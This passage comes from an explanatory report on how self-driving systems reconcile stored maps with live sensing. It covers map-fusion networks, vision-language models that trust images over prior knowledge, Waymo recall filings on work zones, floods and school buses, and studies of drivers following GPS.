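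Traffic signs are easier to detect because they have distinctive shapes and reflective surfaces. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) gives typical error rates for a car's front camera of about 10% for missed signs and 2% for false ones. Suppose that these rates apply at any single spot, that errors are independent, and that signs change as rarely as lanes and crossings do. It would then take three agreeing reports to make a new sign more likely than not, and five to do so for a removed one. The company that edits its map after three reports would have a reasonable rule for new signs, but it would delete too many signs that are still there.

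In the process that Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues describe, the server responds to a first report by leaving the map unchanged and having every vehicle that enters the area send what it detects, until there is enough evidence. This is a sensible use of a weak alarm, because a false one only means collecting some extra data.

The researchers simulated the process with fleets of 5 to 50 vehicles. They gave each sensor its own constant error, like that of a badly mounted camera, so averaging more readings from the same car would not remove it. But they chose at random, separately for each vehicle, which signs it missed. On a real street, a branch that hides a sign from one car will probably hide it from other cars too.

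## How learned models weigh what they remember against what they see

A network that draws the road from both a stored map and live camera images could work without a separate change detector if it gave each source the right weight, relying on the cameras where the view is clear and on the map where a lorry blocks the view. In the Bayesian calculations above, an engineer controls that balance by choosing a change rate and the camera's error rates. A neural network has no such setting, and its reliance on the map comes from training and depends on how often, and in what ways, the training maps were wrong.

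### How a map enters a network

One method treats the map as an extra input that the network consults while it draws. *NavMapFusion*, which researchers from Mercedes-Benz and three universities published in December 2025, starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a road layout. In each layer, the network consults the navigation map first and the camera images second. It does this through attention, which lets each unfinished line collect information from the roads on the map:

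softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q holds a list of d numbers for each unfinished line, while K and V each hold a list for every road on the map. Multiplying Q by K scores how relevant each road is to each line. The softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and the network uses the weights to average the roads' V lists. If the map has two roads and their final scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 88% and 12%. Because the weights must add up to one, they can't both be near zero, even when neither road is relevant. The rest of the network has to learn to discount the irrelevant information.

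The other method uses the stored map as a set of starting guesses. MapEX, the system in *Mind the map!*, has slots like RTMap's, with 20 points for each element, and fills some of these slots with elements of the old map. For each point, it enters two numbers for the position, three for the type (lane divider, road boundary or crossing) and zeros for the rest. The network then compares these guesses with the camera images and adjusts or discards them.

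Those five numbers don't include a date, so the network can't distinguish a crossing that another car confirmed yesterday from one that nobody has checked for three years. It can learn how reliable its training maps were on average, but it can't give an old entry less weight than a new one.

A network may also fail to use a correct map. In one MapEX experiment, the network received the exact road boundaries, yet in two of three training runs it scored below 80 out of 100 on them. Assigning each starting guess to its true element during training, as long as the two were less than a metre apart on average, raised the score to 99.9.

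On the simulated old maps described earlier, which lacked half of their crossings and lane dividers, MapEX scored 85.9 mAP. The same kind of network scored 61.4 with cameras alone and 73.3 with the old map alone, so combining the two helped. But every old map kept its road boundaries, only slightly warped, and MapEX's score of 99.1 on them raised the average. On crossings, MapEX scored 74.1, compared with 59.8 for cameras alone.

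In *M3TR*, Immel, Fehler and colleagues (2024) object that real changes don't remove map elements at random, and that MapEX's training and test streets overlapped. When they rebuilt MapEX and tested it on nuScenes streets that were separate from the training streets, supplying the correct road boundaries raised its average score on everything else by little more than a point.

M3TR first deletes the outdated part of the map, then its network fills the gap using the cameras and the remaining map. The paper scores only the missing parts. With the car's own lane deleted, M3TR scored 56.5 and the paper's version of MapEX scored 52.2, partly because M3TR uses each stored point's position to direct where the network looks in the overhead view. Deleting part of a map leaves the same kind of gap whether a researcher chose that part or roadwork made it outdated, so training on these gaps should carry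 over to real streets better than training on randomly damaged maps.

The drawback is that something else has to identify the outdated elements, and the detectors in the previous section miss many of them. Missed elements stay in the map that M3TR receives. Immel and colleagues note that networks of this type quickly learn to copy stored elements almost unchanged, so they would probably reappear in the finished map.

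### Where a navigation map helps

NavMapFusion's navigation map contains only the lines of roads, taken from OpenStreetMap. The researchers compared networks with and without this map over areas of different sizes, testing them on streets that were not used in training.

| Area drawn around the car | Score without a map | Score with the map | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 30 m | 35.6 | 35.6 | none |
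| 80 × 40 m | 20.9 | 21.9 | 4.8% |
| 100 × 50 m | 22.4 | 26.6 | 18.8% |
| 120 × 60 m | 11.8 | 18.0 | 52.5% |
| 150 × 75 m | 6.1 | 9.6 | 57.4% |

The scoring is more lenient from 100 metres up, which is why those scores don't fall steadily.

The smallest area reaches only about 30 metres ahead of the car, where the cameras have a good view and the map adds nothing. The map's contribution grows as the camera evidence gets weaker, as it should on the Bayesian view. But the percentages overstate the map's usefulness at long range. The 57% gain is only 3.5 points, and the resulting score of 9.6 is hardly good enough for driving.

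The map helped most with pedestrian crossings, even though it doesn't show them. In the best version of the system, the score for crossings rose from 23.4 to 32.1, while the score for lane dividers fell slightly. The researchers explain that roads meeting on the map suggest a junction, and junctions often have crossings. This inference is useful on average, but it would make the network more likely to keep drawing a crossing at a junction where the city has removed it.

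That version scored 27.2 over the 100-metre area. The researchers blanked out the camera information in 30% of its training samples, which forced the network to make more use of the map. They tested wrong maps on the version without this training, which scored 26.6. A network that depended more on its map might well have done worse in those tests.

### Missing roads and wrong places

To imitate an outdated map, the researchers removed some of its roads at random. Once more than 70% of the lines were gone, the network did worse than with no map. This makes sense if the network had learned that a blank area on the map means there is no road. All its training maps were fairly complete, so it had no reason to learn that a blank could also mean missing data.

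They also describe a night scene in which the network left out a road to the left that was missing from the map, and call this over-reliance on the map. But the comparison network, which had no map, missed the same road, so the darkness alone may explain the error. The scores with thinned-out maps are better evidence than this example.

Small errors in position did little harm. The researchers had aligned the navigation maps by hand, and using the unaligned maps lowered the score only from 26.6 to 26.0. Random errors did more harm once their typical size exceeded a metre. A network trained with errors of about a metre kept its best performance even when the test errors were three times as large.

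The harm was much greater when the map showed another place. A map of a different location where a car in the dataset had driven did worse than no map at all (22.4). The researchers also tried maps of random spots in the city, and repeated the training with each kind of wrong map in one sample out of ten.

| Map supplied in the test | Trained on right maps only | Trained with some random spots | Trained with some other real places |
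|---|---|---|---|
| The right map | 26.6 | 25.9 | 24.7 |
| A random spot | 20.1 | 24.4 | – |
| Another real place | 17.8 | – | 24.0 |

The map of another real place probably did more harm than the map of a random spot because it looks right. A map centred on a spot where a car has driven shows a road running under the car, usually with lanes ahead and perhaps a junction. A random spot may be in the middle of a park, and a map of a park contradicts what the cameras show close to the car and may contain few roads that could mislead the network further away.

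The effects of training fit this explanation. Training the network to handle maps of random spots lowered its score with the right map by only 0.7 points, presumably because it could recognise most of the absurd maps and keep using the others. Training it to handle maps of other real places lowered that score by 1.9 points, probably because it couldn't easily distinguish these maps from the right one.

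Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often the car has the wrong map. It raises the score by 6.2 points when the map shows another real place and lowers it by 1.9 when the map is right, so the average score improves only if the map is wrong more than 23% of the time. If the map is wrong on one trip in a thousand, the training is worthwhile only if a point lost on that trip matters about 300 times as much as a point lost on an ordinary one. That weighting could be reasonable for a car that might turn into oncoming traffic, but a developer who looks only at average scores would reject the training.

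Learning to cope with missing roads involved less of a trade-off. Removing 10% of the map's lines during training made the network more robust to incomplete maps, and it still did well with complete ones.

### Practising with bad maps

The share of wrong maps in training acts as the network's prior, like the share of forks in the earlier example. Suppose a camera image is 20 times as likely if the road has changed as if it hasn't. If one training map in ten was wrong, a well-trained network should put the chance of a change at 69%. If only one map in a thousand is wrong on real roads, the correct figure is about 2%. Training with many bad maps makes a network overestimate change. A cautious developer may want that, but the network will also draw changes that haven't happened.

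The opposite mistake, relying too heavily on the map, can have a much larger effect. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-PrevPredMap*, trained one network that always had a map during training. It scored 82.9 with a map and 16.6 without one. About half the elements in the training maps were shifted, by three metres on average, so the network presumably learned to correct a map from the camera images, but it never had to draw a road from the images alone.

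They addressed this by varying the training. Half the samples came with no earlier information, 30% with the network's own recent predictions, and 20% with both those predictions and a damaged map. The resulting network scored 80.9 with a map, two points lower than before, and 74.0 without one, 57 points higher. This was a far better trade-off than NavMapFusion got from training with maps of other places.

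Peng and colleagues then damaged the test maps in ways that the training hadn't included. With a perfect map the network scored 85.6. Adding up to ten false elements lowered that by only 0.4 points, and deleting up to ten real ones lowered it by 3.1. Shifting the whole map by up to three metres lowered the score to 77.0, while shifting elements separately by up to the same distance lowered it to 81.9. Elements that move together still form a believable road, which may again be why they mislead the network more. But the network had been trained on separate shifts and never on a shift of the whole map.

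None of these damaged maps did worse than an empty one, which is encouraging. But Peng and colleagues didn't report scores for a map of another real place, the test that lowered NavMapFusion's score most. The nearest equivalent was a mirror image of the true map. In the example they show, the network drew the real road, not the mirrored one. They give no score for this test and say it doesn't prove that the system would work with maps that are actually out of date. They also used the usual nuScenes scenes, where most test streets appear in the training data, so some of the 74.0 scored without a map may come from streets the network had memorized.

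Immel and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety. They trained one version of M3TR on nine kinds of incomplete map, such as maps with only lane centre lines or only road boundaries. On Argoverse 2, a driving dataset, this version averaged 52.1 over five conditions, compared with 52.6 for networks that each specialised in one condition. With no map, it scored 47.9, while a network that had never trained with maps scored 46.5. On the smaller nuScenes dataset, the all-round version fell further behind the specialists, scoring 24.3 against their 27.2.

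The better score without a map suggests that training with incomplete maps also improves how a network uses its cameras. This could explain why, in NavMapFusion, a network trained with misplaced maps scored higher with a map of the wrong place (24.0) than the comparison network did with no map (22.4). The wrong map can hardly have supplied useful information about the street, so the training itself probably helped.

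All of these results come from artificial damage, so the gap between artificial damage and real changes, mentioned in the previous section, applies to them too. Bateman, a researcher at Nuro, concludes that this gap "limits the utility of current prior-informed HD map prediction models".

One reason is that real changes are orderly. A crew that adds a cycle lane narrows the vehicle lanes, moves the dividers and repaints the markings to match, whereas a program that shifts lines at random produces a road nobody would build. A network can learn to reject such roads and still accept an outdated one, because that road once existed. Wild and colleagues narrowed the gap with realistic edits made by hand, but their networks still drew unchanged elements far better than changed ones.

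### When the picture wins

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, face a similar conflict. Their weights hold general knowledge from training, such as the usual colour of a strawberry, and an image may contradict it. Testing this is easier than rebuilding a street, and researchers can ask the model directly what it sees.

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 500 images of implausible scenes. For each image, they had a separate model write an unfinished sentence that common sense would complete one way and the image another. For example, an image of a wolf howling at the sun came with the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the image, the model LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the image, "moon" dropped to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. In a second model, Gemma3, the probability of "moon" fell from nearly 100%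 to 0.02%.

LLaVA-NeXT still preferred the common-sense word in only 27% of more than 430 such examples. For Gemma3, the paper gives both 24% and 18%. The selection of examples somewhat favoured the image. Ortu and colleagues dropped examples where the model already preferred the unusual word without the image, and from several words that fitted the image they chose the one the model rated most likely after seeing it. Also, "sun" isn't really a mistake, because the sentence could be a caption.

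A test is clearer when each question has only one right answer. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models images of 469 everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour the object in the image was or what colour it usually is. The models answered the first question correctly at least 86% of the time. On the second, which called for memory, they scored between 18% and 56%, mostly because they reported the colour in the image. They answered that same question correctly more than 90% of the time when the image showed the normal colour, so they had learned the usual colours.

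Larger models did better within each family. A version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 18%, and one with 7 billion scored 56%. The largest model in the test had 10 billion, so the results are weak evidence of how the biggest existing models would perform.

### When memory wins

Models can also make the opposite error, answering from what they remember instead of what they see. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called ViSiP-Bench, which contains 4,500 images of rare but possible things, such as a square watermelon. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the leading models tested answered 114.

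Earlier tests assumed that all models expect the same things, but Ma and colleagues found that any two of the six they compared agreed less than 80% of the time. They therefore ask each model every question twice, first without the image to find out what it expects and then with the image. They drop the questions that it answers correctly without the image. Their main measure, the prior adherence rate, is

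adherence = answers that stay at the wrong guess / questions where the guess was wrong

The table gives the rate for six of the 24 models, overall and for three of the test's six categories.

| Model | Overall | Physical properties | Time and space | Science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 12% | 12% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 29% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 13% | 19% | 36% |
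| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 37% | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 55% | 33% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 63% | 41% | 56% | 79% |

Ma and colleagues' figures mostly show the problem improving with scale, although they conclude that it doesn't. In all six families of open models, the largest version kept to its guess less often than the smallest. The rate rose from one size to the next only once, by a negligible 0.15 points.

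A model can have a high rate even if it isn't ignoring the image, because it may be unable to read the boy's handwriting. Arithmetic is then its best evidence, and a Bayesian would also stay with the first guess. The rate therefore reflects both poor image reading and excessive reliance on memory, and much of the improvement in larger models may come from reading images better.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL made both kinds of mistake across the two tests. It often reported a strawberry's visible colour when asked about strawberries in general, and in Ma and colleagues' test it followed its own expectation in more than half of the conflicts. The kind of evidence probably explains much of the difference. A blue strawberry fills the picture, whereas the boy's answer depends on one small digit and contradicts a strong expectation. Physical properties, the category closest to recoloured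 fruit, also had the lowest adherence for nearly every model.

Ma and colleagues also measure how far the image shifts a model's confidence in the right answer:

shift = ln(odds with the image) − ln(odds without it)

In Bayes' rule, this difference is the strength of the evidence. Larger models had more cases with a very large shift, but the share of cases with a small shift didn't fall accordingly, and in some families it rose. When a large model fails to follow the image, its confidence may barely drop, so a developer couldn't count on low confidence as a warning.

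### Inside the models

Both research groups that found that models favoured the image also looked for the parts of the network that resolve the conflict. These models compute attention in hundreds of parallel units called heads, each with its own weighting of the image and the text. LLaVA-NeXT has 1,024 of them. Ortu and colleagues identified the 20 heads that most favoured the common-sense word and the 20 that most favoured the image. The image-favouring heads directed 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the heads that favoured the common-sense word.

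They then changed how much these heads attended to each source. Strengthening the common-sense heads' attention to the text and weakening the image-favouring heads' attention to the image raised LLaVA-NeXT's share of common-sense answers from 27% to 74%. The reverse change lowered it to 16%. The same changes to 100 random heads had little effect. In a separate test, weakening the image-favouring heads left the models just as accurate at recognising ordinary objects, so these heads seem to matter mainly when image and memory conflict.

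Lietzow and colleagues identified a group of attention heads, between 2.5% and 4.8% of the total and mostly in the second half of the network. When they switched off the ones responsible for the decision, 68% to 96% of correct answers from memory changed to the colour in the image, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about the visible colour changed. They conclude that these models report what they see by default and need an extra step to answer from memory.

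These percentages cover only the examples where a model had answered both questions correctly. The two questions also differ in wording, so some of the heads may respond to the word "usually" rather than to the conflict. Lietzow and colleagues checked this by keeping the question the same and changing the image. These heads largely overlapped with the first group. However, switching them off changed up to 41% of answers about the visible colour, so the arrangement may be less lopsided than the main result suggests. The pattern also appeared when implausible scenes replaced recoloured objects, though there were only 17 to 33 usable examples per model.

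In principle, an engineer could use heads like these to turn down the influence of memory when a map is old and turn it up in fog, a setting that a neural network otherwise lacks. But these researchers worked with general models of modest size, and a network that draws roads may not resolve conflicts between memory and observation in the same way.

Changing the prompt did little to help in Ma and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, kept to its wrong guess in 42.7% of conflicts. Telling it to focus on the image lowered the rate to 40.6%, and asking it to reason step by step raised it to 47.7%. The longer reasoning may have given the model more chances to return to its wrong guess.

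Further training worked better. Penalising answers that the model would also give to a blank image cut the rate to 32.1%, but it also lowered the model's score on a test of everyday photographs from 71.5 to 53.1. Ma and colleagues' own method finds expectations that the model holds with more than 90% confidence and trains it on short written descriptions of real exceptions. This lowered the rate to 35.1% and left the photograph score unchanged. The comparison resembles the one between NavMapFusion and Uni-PrevPredMap. A model that learns to distrust its memory in general loses useful knowledge, while one that learns where exceptions occur can keep most of it.

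### From strawberries to street corners

The picture tests are more relevant to a mapless car, whose weights hold knowledge of typical roads, than to a car with an outdated HD map. A blue strawberry is an exception to a rule that still holds for nearly all strawberries, whereas a map that shows a removed stop sign used to be right about that corner and is now wrong. Reading 114 where the boy wrote 110 is the same sort of error as drawing a fork as a straight road. Ma and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to knowledge that changes quickly.

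Another difference is that the image in their test is always clear and correct. A model that ignored its memory would get a perfect score, but a car that did the same would drive past every stop sign hidden behind a lorry. Lietzow and colleagues do include cases where memory is right, but the wording of the question indicates which source to use, a hint that a car doesn't get at a junction.

A removed stop sign also gives less clear contrary evidence than a blue strawberry, whose colour is plainly visible, because the empty space could mean that the camera has missed the sign. ExelMap detected most new crossings but few removed ones, which suggests that absence may be much harder for networks to recognise, although its training data were lopsided too.

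A closer test would vary the map and the view separately. Researchers would need real streets with both a correct and an outdated map, and would record each street once with a clear view and once with the changed spot hidden. A well-balanced network should draw the true road when the view is clear, whichever map it has. When the spot is hidden, it should follow the map but report less confidence. If the map is also outdated, the network cannot draw the road correctly, and only its lower confidence could prompt the car to slow down.

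## What robotaxis did when the road had changed

A driverless car with low confidence in its model of the road still needs some rule for how cautiously to drive. Recall filings are some of the best evidence of how cars in service respond in that situation. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and describe the events that led to the recall. Waymo's freeway recall of June 2026 was its sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Earlier recalls concerned floods, school buses, towed vehicles and low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles.

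These filings are a one-sided sample, because a car that drives into roadworks can lead to a recall, while a car that stops for no good reason mostly just delays the traffic behind it. The number of recalled vehicles is also a poor measure of how often something went wrong, because a single event can lead to the recall of a whole fleet that shares the faulty software.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo launched freeway rides in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, contains Waymo's account of 13 entries into freeway roadworks the following spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the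 cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction.

One passenger, Elliot Slade, said the car reached 70 mph in the construction lane and that "no one was picking up" (The Washington Times, 2026). None of the 13 entries caused a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and SFist (2026) reported that the suspension covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The company started installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one.

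This didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", so the last three cars drove past cones three days after the update.

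California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes two of the events behind the ban. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The ban took effect on 11 November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and the DMV said the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections made after 18 May. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. It was still working on a remedy in late November.

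Waymo reported 13 entries over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. The fleet had grown and freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring period, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen. Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on two days, so they probably reflect a few difficult sites more than 13 separate failures.

A better measure would be the share of closures that the cars handled correctly. If the fleet met 500 closed lanes a day, 11 entries in 40 days would mean it handled over 99.9% of them correctly. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but closed lanes are too small a part of driving to affect that average much. The DMV still called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because workers and equipment were in the closed lanes. This is reasonable under the threshold rule, since the possible harm to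 people on foot can make even a very small error rate unacceptable.

### Was an outdated map to blame?

Waymo doesn't attribute the spring entries to an outdated map, and it left the "cause" field of the filing blank. The filing establishes where the cars went and what Waymo changed afterwards, but not what the cars' maps showed, whether anyone had added the closures to them, or what the sensors detected.

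The permanent map may well have been correct, since the lanes were still there and would reopen when the crews left. The cars needed a temporary note of the closure added to it. When a company leaves temporary changes to onboard detection, as Argo did, the car's recognition of signs and cones is the last protection against entering a closure.

Someone knew about the roadworks in Phoenix before Waymo's cars arrived. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones, which suggests that the cars didn't have this information in a useful form. The filing doesn't show whether Waymo never received the schedules or had them and failed to use them. The cars also failed to recognise the ramp signs, so there were at least two chances to stop each car from entering.

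A schedule of closures can be wrong too, because a crew may cancel work or start late. Suppose one planned closure in five doesn't happen. A car that avoids every ramp on the list will then make a needless detour one time in five, but the 80% chance of a closure is still far above the 9% threshold in the earlier freeway example. The car also can't assume an unlisted ramp is open, since emergency repairs don't appear on a schedule made the week before.

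The Bay Area entries are harder to explain. Waymo said in its filing that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. Either failure could produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a car has a 10% chance of hitting a merging vehicle if it stays in its lane, and the lane behind the cones has a 90% chance of being closed. If either mistake has a harm of 100, the expected harm is 10 for staying and 90 for crossing the cones. The car would cross only if its estimates were badly wrong. It might put the chance of a closure below 10%, which would mean it had failed to detect the construction zone. Or it might detect the zone but put the harm of entering it below about 11, which would mean it gave the hazard too little weight. Better detection would correct only the first error, but Waymo's June software addressed both.

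The cars may have been avoiding another hazard, such as a merging vehicle, when they drove towards the construction workers. If so, telling them to be more cautious wouldn't have been enough.

The Burlingame entries also show a weakness in relying on cars to warn the rest of the fleet about a changed road. If the first car doesn't recognise a closure, it can't warn the others, and the next two may make the same mistake. A person who notices that the first car has entered would have to send the warning.

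None of this shows that the cars would have done better without an HD map, because a car without one also has to recognise cones and closure signs.

### Slowing down for deep water

The flood recall gives a much clearer example of a car that detected a hazard and continued. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop in such conditions. Waymo again left the cause blank in the report.

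Slowing down for a possible hazard can be a sensible compromise, but only if it makes the hazard much less dangerous. In the earlier freeway example it removed most of the harm, but deep water can make a car lose control even at a modest speed. If slowing down reduces the harm only from 100 to 80, and the other figures in that example stay the same, it is the best choice only when the chance of deep water is between about 5% and 10%, and above that range the car should stop.

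Waymo said the defect was limited to "higher speed roadways". Its software may have been less likely to stop there because of the danger from traffic behind, but the filing doesn't confirm this. The car may also have had trouble judging the depth, since shallow and deep water can look alike from above. A map with road heights could help by showing how far the road dips below the water's edge.

### Moving off too soon

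NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes other Waymo cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. They drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in the arm. They had responded to the bus, so a failure to detect it can't be the whole explanation.

Waymo's software update didn't end the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, and that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked. The timing of the violations is weaker evidence against the update than it seems, because the cars had spent many more months on the road with the update than without it. Still, an effective update should have left few violations.

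On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall over intersections where a person directs traffic. In the collision that prompted it, a car followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car apparently acted as if the officer's order had ended when it could no longer see the officer.

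Suppose officers hold traffic for 30 seconds on average, and an order to stop is equally likely to end at any moment. If the officer has been hidden for three seconds, there is still about a 90% chance that the order is in force. If a collision is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary wait, the car should stay put for about two minutes unless it gets a new signal. But if the officer has left, a car following this rule will block the intersection for two minutes. It would be better for the car to edge forward for a clearer view, if it can do so without entering the path of other traffic.

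The table sorts the events by what most likely went wrong.

| Event | Likely failure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Knowledge not passed on, and signs not recognised | Waymo reports the missed signs. The rest is an inference from the advance planning |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Hazard not recognised, or given too little weight | Waymo's wording allows either or both |
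| Freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Hazard not recognised, possibly also too little weight | Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" |
| Highway patrol traffic break, November 2026 | Unclear | The car may have mistaken the patrol vehicles for slow traffic |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Hazard recognised but given too little weight | Strong, since the car detected the water and slowed |
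| School buses, recalled December 2025 | Hazard recognised but given too little weight | Strong, since the cars had begun to respond |
| Hidden police officer, recalled November 2026 | Order recognised, then given too little weight | Fairly strong, though the public accounts are brief |

Better maps could have helped most in Phoenix, where people knew about the closures in advance. Maps could do little to help a car respond to a school bus or a police officer, and in both cases Waymo's cars seem to have had enough information to determine that they should wait.

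### Restrictions and remote help

Waymo responded to the flood the same day, partly by changing the cars' maps, to keep its cars out of places and weather where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. A map can record that a road tends to flood, since that changes slowly, but it can't show whether the road is under water tonight. The restriction works even when a car can't recognise the water.

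The drawback is that the company has to predict where the danger will be. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because its cars were driving into flooded areas, according to SFist. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the flood recall, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

A broad restriction also disrupts many trips that would have gone well. Suppose Waymo made 100,000 freeway trips during the 40 days of the autumn incidents. A car would then have entered a closed lane about once every 9,000 trips. Suspending freeway service would be worthwhile only if an entry was more than 9,000 times as bad as making one trip slower. That seems plausible, since an entry could kill a construction worker. But the cars would have to use city streets instead, which have more junctions and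 pedestrians, so a suspension would add some danger as well as delay.

A narrower restriction would cover only freeways with planned roadworks. It would preserve more trips, but the cars would have to handle any closure missing from the schedules. Waymo tried a similar approach in June, combining better information about planned closures with better on-board detection, but later returned to a complete suspension.

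The June remedy also made more remote assistance available if a car entered a freeway construction zone. At 70 mph, a car travels nearly a kilometre in 30 seconds, so a remote worker could easily respond too late. The new software gives the worker more time by slowing the car when it detects a possible construction zone. Remote assistance is less useful when the car doesn't recognise the zone, because nothing prompts it to slow down or ask for help.

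### Stalled at dark traffic lights

Waymo's robotaxis made the opposite mistake in December 2025, when they stalled at junctions in San Francisco after a power cut turned off traffic lights. Waymo had to pull its cars from the road because they couldn't operate without working signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

A map showing traffic lights at these junctions would still have been correct, and so would a camera that detected no light from them. The cars needed a suitable response to a temporary change. Human drivers usually treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, which lets traffic keep moving slowly. In a long power cut, a car that waits for the light to come back blocks the road, even though waiting may seem safer for that car.

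Asking for human help can make this worse if every car needs it at the same time. Suppose a fleet has 300 cars in the affected area and enough remote staff to answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car asks for help once an hour, so the staff receive five requests a minute and can answer them promptly. During the power cut, each car reaches an unlit traffic light after two minutes of driving and waits for permission to continue.

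The staff can release only 20 cars a minute, so releasing all 300 once takes 15 minutes. Each car drives for two of those minutes and waits for the other 13, so about 260 cars are standing still at any moment. They have blocked junctions across the area, although the same decision would be harmless if only one car made it.

Hiring more remote staff would help, but they would have to answer 150 requests a minute to keep up, many of them from cars that had no need to wait. If the cars handled nine out of ten dark traffic lights without asking, demand would fall to 15 requests a minute, which the existing staff could manage. The cars could treat an ordinary junction as an all-way stop and ask for help only where a broken signal, heavy traffic or a hidden pedestrian crossing made that unsafe.

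The company could also use the first few requests to warn the rest of the fleet. A car waiting at a dark traffic light has already detected the problem and can report it, unlike a car that fails to notice a row of cones marking a closure. Once cars report dark signals at several neighbouring junctions, the company can infer a power cut and route other cars around the area before they join the queue.

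## Whether people catch an outdated map

Supporters of all four views tend to rely on a person to catch what the machine misses. Map companies invite the public to report errors, Tesla expects drivers to take over at roadworks, and a robotaxi that can't decide what to do may call remote staff. Drivers have followed satellite navigation for decades, and their accidents suggest how relying on a person can fail.

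### Drivers who followed the device

For *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues collected news reports of serious incidents involving navigation devices and apps. They searched English-language articles published since 2010, removed opinion columns and duplicates, and kept 158 incidents, in which 52 people died. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science then classified each incident.

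Of the 120 incidents with an identifiable technological cause, 64 (53%) involved a map that showed a real road but omitted or misstated an attribute that affects whether a vehicle can use it safely, such as its width, its surface or the height of a bridge over it. Only five involved a missing or incorrect object, such as the road itself.

The researchers did not count outdated entries separately. Three incidents involved a temporary blockage, which probably appeared after somebody mapped the road. But 17 involved clearance heights, which the maps may never have included, so those maps may have been incomplete rather than outdated. The study is therefore good evidence that people follow wrong maps, but much weaker evidence about outdated ones.

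Many of these drivers could have seen the danger. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges made up 42% of the crashes, compared with less than 2% in a representative sample of US crashes. Newspapers may favour unusual accidents, but that alone can't easily explain so large a gap.

The study can't show how often people catch an error, because news reports leave out drivers who notice a closed road and turn round. If maps directed drivers into danger a million times a year and drivers noticed in 99.99% of cases, there would still be 100 accidents a year to report.

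Among incidents where the articles made clear whether the driver was local, 78% involved people from elsewhere. This doesn't prove that visitors are more at risk, since people use navigation more when they are away from home. A higher risk is plausible, though, because visitors can't compare the device with memory and can only check it against what they see through the windscreen. One driver who ended up in a swamp said that she didn't know the area and "just thought it was okay".

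The device can also hide the conflict from the driver. Navigation software corrects small satellite errors by moving the car's displayed position to the nearest road. In three incidents, all in the evening, people drove along a railway track that ran beside a road. Lin and colleagues think this correction probably made the drivers believe they were still on the road. They suggest that a device that detects a small but persistent mismatch should ask the driver to look outside and check.

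### Why people keep following

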